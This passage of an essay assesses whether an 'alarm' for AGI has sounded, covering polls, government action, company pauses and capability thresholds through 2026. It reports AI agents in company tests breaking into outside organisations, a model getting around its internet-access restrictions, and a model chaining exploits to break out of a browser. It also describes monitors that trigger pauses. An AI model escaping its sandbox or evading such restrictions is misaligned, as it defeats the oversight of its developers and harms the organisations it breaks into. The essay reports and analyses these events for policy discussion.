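Other people continued to dismiss the worry. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) compared the warnings to science fiction, though it granted that the people giving them were sincere. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, described 2023 and early 2024 as banner years for "technopanics", their term for intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology.

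### Governments act, then retreat

Governments did more in response to these warnings than companies did. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which includes duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

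Governments then put less emphasis on safety. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 called it the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Within months, the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

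American states continued to regulate AI. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, but a year later he signed a narrower one that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

Governments treated the warnings of 2023 much like a false alarm. No AI catastrophe followed within two years, so politicians who preferred to talk about growth could do so with few consequences. The warnings hadn't predicted a catastrophe by 2025, but people can't tell from a bare statement of risk how long to stay worried.

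### The call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and more than 100,000 other people signed too, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

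By then, people of very different politics could share this concern in public. The heads of the leading AI companies had said the danger was serious when they signed the sentence about extinction in 2023, but they were not willing to promise to stop and did not sign a call for a ban.

Few people in power took up the proposal over the next year. In June 2026 an essay in Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, said that the US government had begun to take AI's hacking abilities seriously but was "still missing the bigger picture". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

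### July to November 2026

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal tests, a group of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during its tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. These warning shots showed that existing systems could escape their makers' control and do harm, but not how close AGI was.

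More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Pachocki of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause.

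In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models. In September, after an internal model bypassed its restrictions on internet access, the company paused training and testing of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

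On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, he proposed independent reviewers inside each company, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement. Each of the three now knew the others' positions and knew that they knew his, so their stated wish to slow down was close to common knowledge.

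The White House was not persuaded. *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (Channels TV, 2026) reported that officials had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to hold back its rivals when the company said in June that the world should have the option of a pause. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

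Trump discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of their agenda. After they met, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further on 30 November. Amodei said that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and said society could revise those limits as safeguards improved.

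OpenAI's September pause followed a lapse in its security, but Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had led to Anthropic's delay. If so, Anthropic was responding to what it expected its next systems to be able to do, as people would respond to an alarm. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

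The delay is still small compared with the speed of progress. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time and 14 days is about a ninth. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects, which according to Amodei would make up some of the lost time.

### How American opinion moved

The table gives three series of polls of American adults. Pew's question is the one about concern and excitement. YouGov asked people how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and the table combines the answers "very" and "somewhat". Besides the April 2023 poll, YouGov published one figure for November 2023 and two for 2025, and MarketingProfs reported one for late 2024. The last column shows the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figures for April 2025 and March 2026 are from Quinnipiac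 University (2026), and the September figure is from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November–December) | – |
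| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 44% (April) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | – | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

Concern about extinction was already at 46% before the extinction statement came out, and fell ten points over the next 20 months. The fall is too large to be chance, since the late-2024 sample of 1,110 people has a margin of error of about three points. The starting figure may have been a little high, because the April 2023 respondents had just answered the question about a pause. Even so, the statement that did most to make this worry respectable among experts seems to have had no lasting effect on how many Americans shared it.

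The events of 2026 are harder to judge. The break-ins, the pauses and Amodei's essay all came between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, but its figure hardly changed. Most of the rise had come in the year before. Pew asked its latest question in June, before any of these events.

Other polls from that autumn found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September. The 63% includes 26% who saw only a "moderate" risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Another 20% called the risk significant, and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

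People can also be "concerned" about an outcome they think very unlikely, because it would be terrible. In a follow-up to its April 2023 poll, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. These polls are better evidence that people feel free to express concern than that they think AGI is near.

Public events since 2022 make pluralistic ignorance less likely. A worried American who reads the news would find it hard to believe that she is alone, even if she would have believed it in 2017.

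Concern has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, but 7 points less likely in 2026.

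The wording of the question matters here too. In March 2026, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* found that 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. But by October, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If the two parties are the rival camps that Grace described, the next event may persuade only one of them.

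### Scoring the essay

Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no general agreement that AGI was near, and so far he has been right. The AI researchers in the Cybernews poll fell far short of the 90% agreement that McCluskey suggested as the threshold for an alarm. Most of the public agrees that AI is developing too fast (64% in the October poll), but this is an opinion about how companies should behave, and someone can hold it without expecting AGI for decades.

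He also predicted that heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against alarm. This has turned out partly wrong. LeCun still says that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and in September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have written essays asking for limits on their own products, and employees of Google and Meta signed the letter about pacing. According to the essay, though, the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so a defender could say that this is happening now, but that defence works only if AGI is very close.

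His third prediction was that any general panic would be unrelated to how close AGI was, would probably be caused by a Hollywood film, and would be about "relatively trivial dangers". He seems to have been wrong about the cause, since concern in 2023 followed real advances in AI and the debate of 2026 followed real break-ins. The evidence supports him better on timing. If AI's time horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR found for the period since 2023, it grew more than twentyfold while YouGov's measure of concern fell from 46% to 36%.

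In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Misuse of AI matters, but Yudkowsky had a different danger in mind.

Nobody can fully judge Yudkowsky's claim until AGI arrives, because he denied that there would be an accepted sign ten, five or two years beforehand. If AGI arrives in 2027, the executives' agreement of September 2026 came too late to count against him. If it arrives in 2036, the executives will have publicly asked for a slowdown ten years ahead, which his essay gave readers little reason to expect.

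### Did an alarm ring?

These events can be read as an alarm that people have partly heeded. Public concern rose by 14 points within a year of ChatGPT, governments set up institutes to test AI, and by 2026 two leading companies were delaying their own models, though both admitted this put them at a competitive disadvantage. Yudkowsky expected the fear of looking foolish to prevent such responses. Yet Amodei announced his delay eleven days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation in history, when he had good reason to avoid unsettling investors.

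The weakness of this reading is that it counts about a dozen events over four years as one alarm. Concern rose, fell and rose again, and each event moved a somewhat different group of people. This is much more like the gradual escalation Grace described than the alarm Yudkowsky said would never come. The two companies may also have been reacting mainly to what they saw in their own laboratories, and might have done the same without any public debate.

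A second reading is that speaking up became socially acceptable, but people never agreed on what to do. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, for example, signed "Pacing the Frontier" but wrote that he didn't know what form the tools for slowing down should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also signed. He wanted companies to design the system for slowing down voluntarily before the government stepped in, whereas Amodei now argues that only a law can make all of them comply.

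The public is divided as well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue unabated. In the toy formula, q therefore depends on the action. If those who want a full stop would also welcome a slowdown, a company that slowed down could expect about 77% of Americans to approve, but one that stopped could be sure of only 30%. People can now express worry safely, but they still run some risk of ridicule if they take drastic precautions.

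On the third reading, the main obstacle has always been competition rather than a lack of permission, because a company or country that stops alone risks falling behind its rivals. "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. Homeland Security Newswire compares the situation to that of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Altman and Brockman want common industry standards partly so that a company that takes longer over safety doesn't lose out to faster rivals.

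In the test proposed earlier, a company's managers imagine that everyone would admire them for delaying but that no competitor would follow. The situation in September 2026 came close to this. Amodei's two best-known rivals publicly agreed with him, and most Americans wanted slower development. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, Anthropic could have announced a long pause, but it announced a delay of at least six weeks. This is what the formula predicts when S(1 − q) has fallen close to zero and C is still large.

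However, OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down without a binding agreement, so competition has not made restraint impossible. Permission may still have mattered, because companies could hardly negotiate a slowdown while their leaders thought it embarrassing to propose one. Schulman thought the letter was valuable mainly because it made people jointly aware that they needed to coordinate. Fear of ridicule may have been the first obstacle, and may have kept people from seeing the harder problem of coordination.

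The second and third readings are compatible, and together they explain more than the first, but they lead to different predictions. If disagreement is the main obstacle, most companies would comply with a law that settled what they must do, even if it applied only in the United States. If the main obstacle is competition, American companies would resist such a law for as long as Chinese companies were free to ignore it. Anthropic's decision will be an earlier test. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January, and its competitors may have released stronger models by then.

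## What should one do if no alarm is coming?

Yudkowsky wanted people to start work on alignment at once, but the lack of an alarm can't justify that by itself. Someone who expects no alarm but sees little danger has no reason to act. So he also argued that putting the work off is usually a mistake, whatever signals come later.

### The case for starting now

Yudkowsky said that anyone who knew Russell's spaceship would arrive in thirty years should spend at least five minutes by the clock, and preferably two hours, looking for something to do before deciding there is nothing to do yet. Someone who looked and found nothing would be alarmed, and would ask whether anyone else had an idea. He took the calm of people who called alignment research premature as a sign that they hadn't looked.

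In Russell's analogy, astronomers know that the alien ship exists and when it will land, while people disagree about both the danger from AGI and when it will arrive. Still, astronomers would have good reason to study an object with only a 10% chance of being a ship, because studying it would take few resources. The comparison is therefore a good argument for thinking, planning and some research, but a much weaker one for expensive steps such as delaying a profitable product.

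Yudkowsky also wanted anyone who planned to start later to say what they would do and when. As a check, he suggested that every six months they spend a couple of hours devising the best alignment scheme they could for current technology, do some work on it, and publish the result, so that they would be embarrassed if they hadn't really tried. He gave similar advice to students who planned to donate to charity later. They should give about $5 every three months, never the same amount or to the same organisation twice in a row, so that they got used to reconsidering instead of saying "later". Yudkowsky's request is a fair test of whether somebody has a plan, but a person who fails it can still be right that the work should wait.

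Yudkowsky's bleakest argument was the "law of continued failure", which holds that a country careless enough to protect each bank account with an unencrypted nine-digit password will also respond badly after thieves publish a hundred million of those passwords. He reasoned that a country able to respond well would not have set up its banks that way. Similarly, he expected institutions that ignore AGI when it seems thirty years away to mishandle an uncertain sign that it is five years away.

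The record is less bleak than the law implies. Several Asian governments built better health agencies after SARS and acted early in 2020, and New York changed its fire laws after deadly fires. OpenAI's record in 2026 fits the law better. It tightened its security after the July break-in at Hugging Face, but in September another of its models got around its internet restrictions. The law is a reasonable default expectation, but institutions break it too often for it to be called a law. It also fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because if institutions can't respond to clear signs, an alarm would do little good and its absence hardly matters.

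### Why the lack of an alarm is not evidence of fire

Grace agreed that people shouldn't wait for an alarm, but disagreed that they should therefore act. She argued that if people's best guess was that they should do nothing about AGI, learning that no alarm will sound gives them no reason to "jump into action", because it isn't evidence for or against a fire.

To see how much the missing alarm can change, suppose a precaution takes 5 units of resources. If the danger is real, the precaution is worth 20 units to someone who starts now and 12 to someone who starts only after a clear signal. If the danger turns out not to be real, someone who waits uses none.

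| Chance that the danger is real | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if a clear signal will come | Value of waiting if none will come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | +1.4 | 0 |
| 30% | +1 | +2.1 | 0 |
| 50% | +5 | +3.5 | 0 |

A person who puts the danger at 30% should wait if she can count on a signal and act now if she can't, so Yudkowsky's claim changes her decision. At 50% she should act now either way. At 20% she should wait if a signal is coming. If none is coming, she should do nothing, because acting now would lose 1 on average. With these values, the lack of an alarm is a reason to act now only for people who put the danger between 25% and about 38%.

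The table also leaves out the case Grace thinks is normal, in which evidence builds up without ever producing agreement. Someone who started at 20% can then act when their own estimate passes 25%, so they don't have to choose between acting now and waiting forever. Yudkowsky would answer that they will keep mistaking their embarrassment for uncertainty, and so never notice that their estimate has risen.

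To correct for that mistake, Grace suggests that people ask whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among their current associates, and adjust their level of concern if so. In the toy formula, this means setting S, the penalty for looking foolish, to zero before judging the evidence.

Nobody knows how large the correction should be. Grace asked readers to suppose that shame partly explains their calm about soil loss, spiders, chemicals in paint, and the conspiracy theory that Democratic politicians drink children's blood. The correction applies to all of these, so it can't show which are dangerous. Some people may also need to correct downwards. When Grace polled her Twitter followers, a fair number said they felt pressure to take a precaution more often than to skip one. Someone whose friends all expect AGI next year should probably be less worried than they are.

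### Which work can wait

Later work is better informed, which is a better argument for waiting than the lack of agreement about dates. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the difficulty of seeing far ahead to nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that she chose the wrong approach, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Had she waited, she could have chosen better. But Ord found that this argument applies to only some kinds of work.

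| Kind of work | Usual effect of delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on one particular danger or method | More valuable | People know better what matters and have better tools |
| Deciding which problems to work on | Less valuable | People spend longer heading in the wrong direction |
| Training people and improving organisations | Less valuable | They have fewer years to use what they gain |
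| Recruiting people and raising money | Less valuable | Growth has less time to compound |
| Research in which each step depends on the last | Less valuable | Extra people can't do the later steps early |

Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also guessed that an hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of work by others. He was least sure about research that has to happen in sequence, and he allowed that some specific research should start early because it can show whether a danger is real or win respect for the field.

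Yudkowsky's own essay gives some support to Ord. The alignment problems he listed in 2017 included how to get a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, to pursue goals in the outside world instead of the reward signal. Few people at the time expected large language models to dominate the field, and anyone who waited would have known much better what kind of system to study.

But Ord proposed a schedule for the work, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from people who delay. He wanted more work on direction, skills and growth over the decade ending in 2024, and more research on specific risks after that. The schedule relied on a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers gave the same chance by 2050. By Ord's schedule, research on specific risks should now be increasing.

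In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord put his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive in between 3 and 100 years. He used the term to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that was doubling the rate of scientific progress. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that August, he said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

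Ord thinks waiting for this uncertainty to clear is a mistake, because by then only hurried responses will probably be possible. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He wants governments to prepare for advanced AI to arrive early, but also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

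A book, for instance, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If it would otherwise do three times as much good as a quicker project, it is still worth about 2.4 times as much. For someone who puts that chance at 80%, the book is worth only 0.6 times as much, so the quicker project is better. Ord adds that direct work on safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Yudkowsky made the same point, saying that a latecomer could add little.

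### How to build an alarm

If real fire alarms depend on institutions, people could try to build one for AGI. Grace suggested more than a dozen measures that might make caution easier, whether or not the result counts as an alarm. Her evidence comes mainly from films of experiments and from everyday life.

Her most direct proposal is to agree on a measure before anyone reaches it. Researchers would choose benchmarks that leave little room for judgement, persuade respected authorities to accept what each score means and what precautions should follow, and then publish how far away the score is. The measure needn't be accurate as long as it triggers a call for specific people to do a specific thing. This argument is more persuasive for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. A laboratory can afford a security check at an arbitrary score, but stopping work for six months at an arbitrary score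 would waste a great deal of money, and its staff would soon want to change the rule.

Grace also wants companies to appoint the equivalent of fire wardens. A warden would oversee each project's safety assessments and could order people to stop work on a project. The rules should come from people outside the situation, like the dean who writes an evacuation policy. A warden who reports to the head of the project would be much less independent than one who answers to a regulator.

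Other proposals don't require an authority. Grace imagines splitting an auditorium of 500 people who can hear an alarm into a hundred rooms of five. If one person gets up to leave, each of the others in her room sees a quarter of their companions leaving, compared with about 0.2% in the full auditorium. A conference organiser could apply this by having people discuss AI risk in pairs, then in small groups, before anyone speaks to the whole room. This would help most where researchers are hiding their worries from one another, though the 2022 survey of language researchers suggests that this was not common in their field.

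A person can also write down in advance what events would make her change her mind or her work. Grace argues that if such an event happens and the person doesn't want to act, she will at least notice that her standards have slipped. This protects her against the habit Yudkowsky described of deciding after each success that the task was easy. A survey could ask AI researchers for such triggers and follow up when the events occurred.

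### Capability thresholds

The leading AI companies have already written rules of this kind for themselves. Under a capability threshold, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must take certain precautions before releasing it or developing it further. OpenAI published its first set of rules in December 2023. In the revised version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

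Each had two levels. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company had to have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

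The Critical level for self-improvement comes closest to an alarm for AGI. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress five times as fast as in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was only about a doubling of the pace of progress. Reaching a cybersecurity level shows that a system is dangerous, not that AGI is near, but in 2026 these levels provided the first test of whether a company would act on its highest threshold.

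### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

A model reaches the Critical cybersecurity level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have met this definition. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions.

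On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra had combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a browser and run commands on the computer, and had gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

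In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing Astra two days later, but at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks by mistake.

The threshold seems to have made caution easier, because OpenAI's managers could point to a published rule when they delayed a valuable product. But the company also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for slowing down, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the threshold.

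OpenAI itself decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test results using "holistic judgment" and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject it. The group can advise against a release but, unlike Grace's warden, can't order a halt. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The company denied it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

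Outsiders can check only part of this. Because OpenAI published its definition, Encode AI and the Midas Project could argue that the company had crossed its own line. But words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for dispute, and the framework left OpenAI to decide when a model needed outside testing. In August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but the evidence it presented on 1 September was mostly from its own evaluations. Limiting access to the model's most dangerous abilities was a sensible precaution, but it meant that fewer people could check them.

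OpenAI had only partly decided its response beforehand. It had promised to halt until it specified safeguards for the Critical level, but in 2025 it had not yet written them. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule out the Critical level, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So the company decided on its safeguards while a model was waiting for release. In a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what score would have been too low.

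OpenAI did set one response in advance that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors OpenAI's most capable models during training and testing. If the software raises its most serious kind of alert, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This is much closer to a real fire alarm, because staff are expected to stop without first being convinced of the danger.

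### Promises that bend under competition

A company that writes its own rule can also weaken it. OpenAI once said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), but dropped that limit in the 2025 revision. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival.

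Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. When OpenAI paused some of its training that August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

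One argument for the change is that a company may be wrong to keep a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to delay alone, the disadvantages of delay outweighed the benefits because rivals carried on. But an exception for competition weakens the rule most when several companies are competing closely, which is also when each is under the most pressure to take risks.

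Anthropic delayed its next model in November, though no pledge required it to. This shows that a company can be cautious without a binding rule, but nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the delay. A law that set the same threshold and response for every developer would remove the main reason for the exception, at least among companies in the countries that enforced it.
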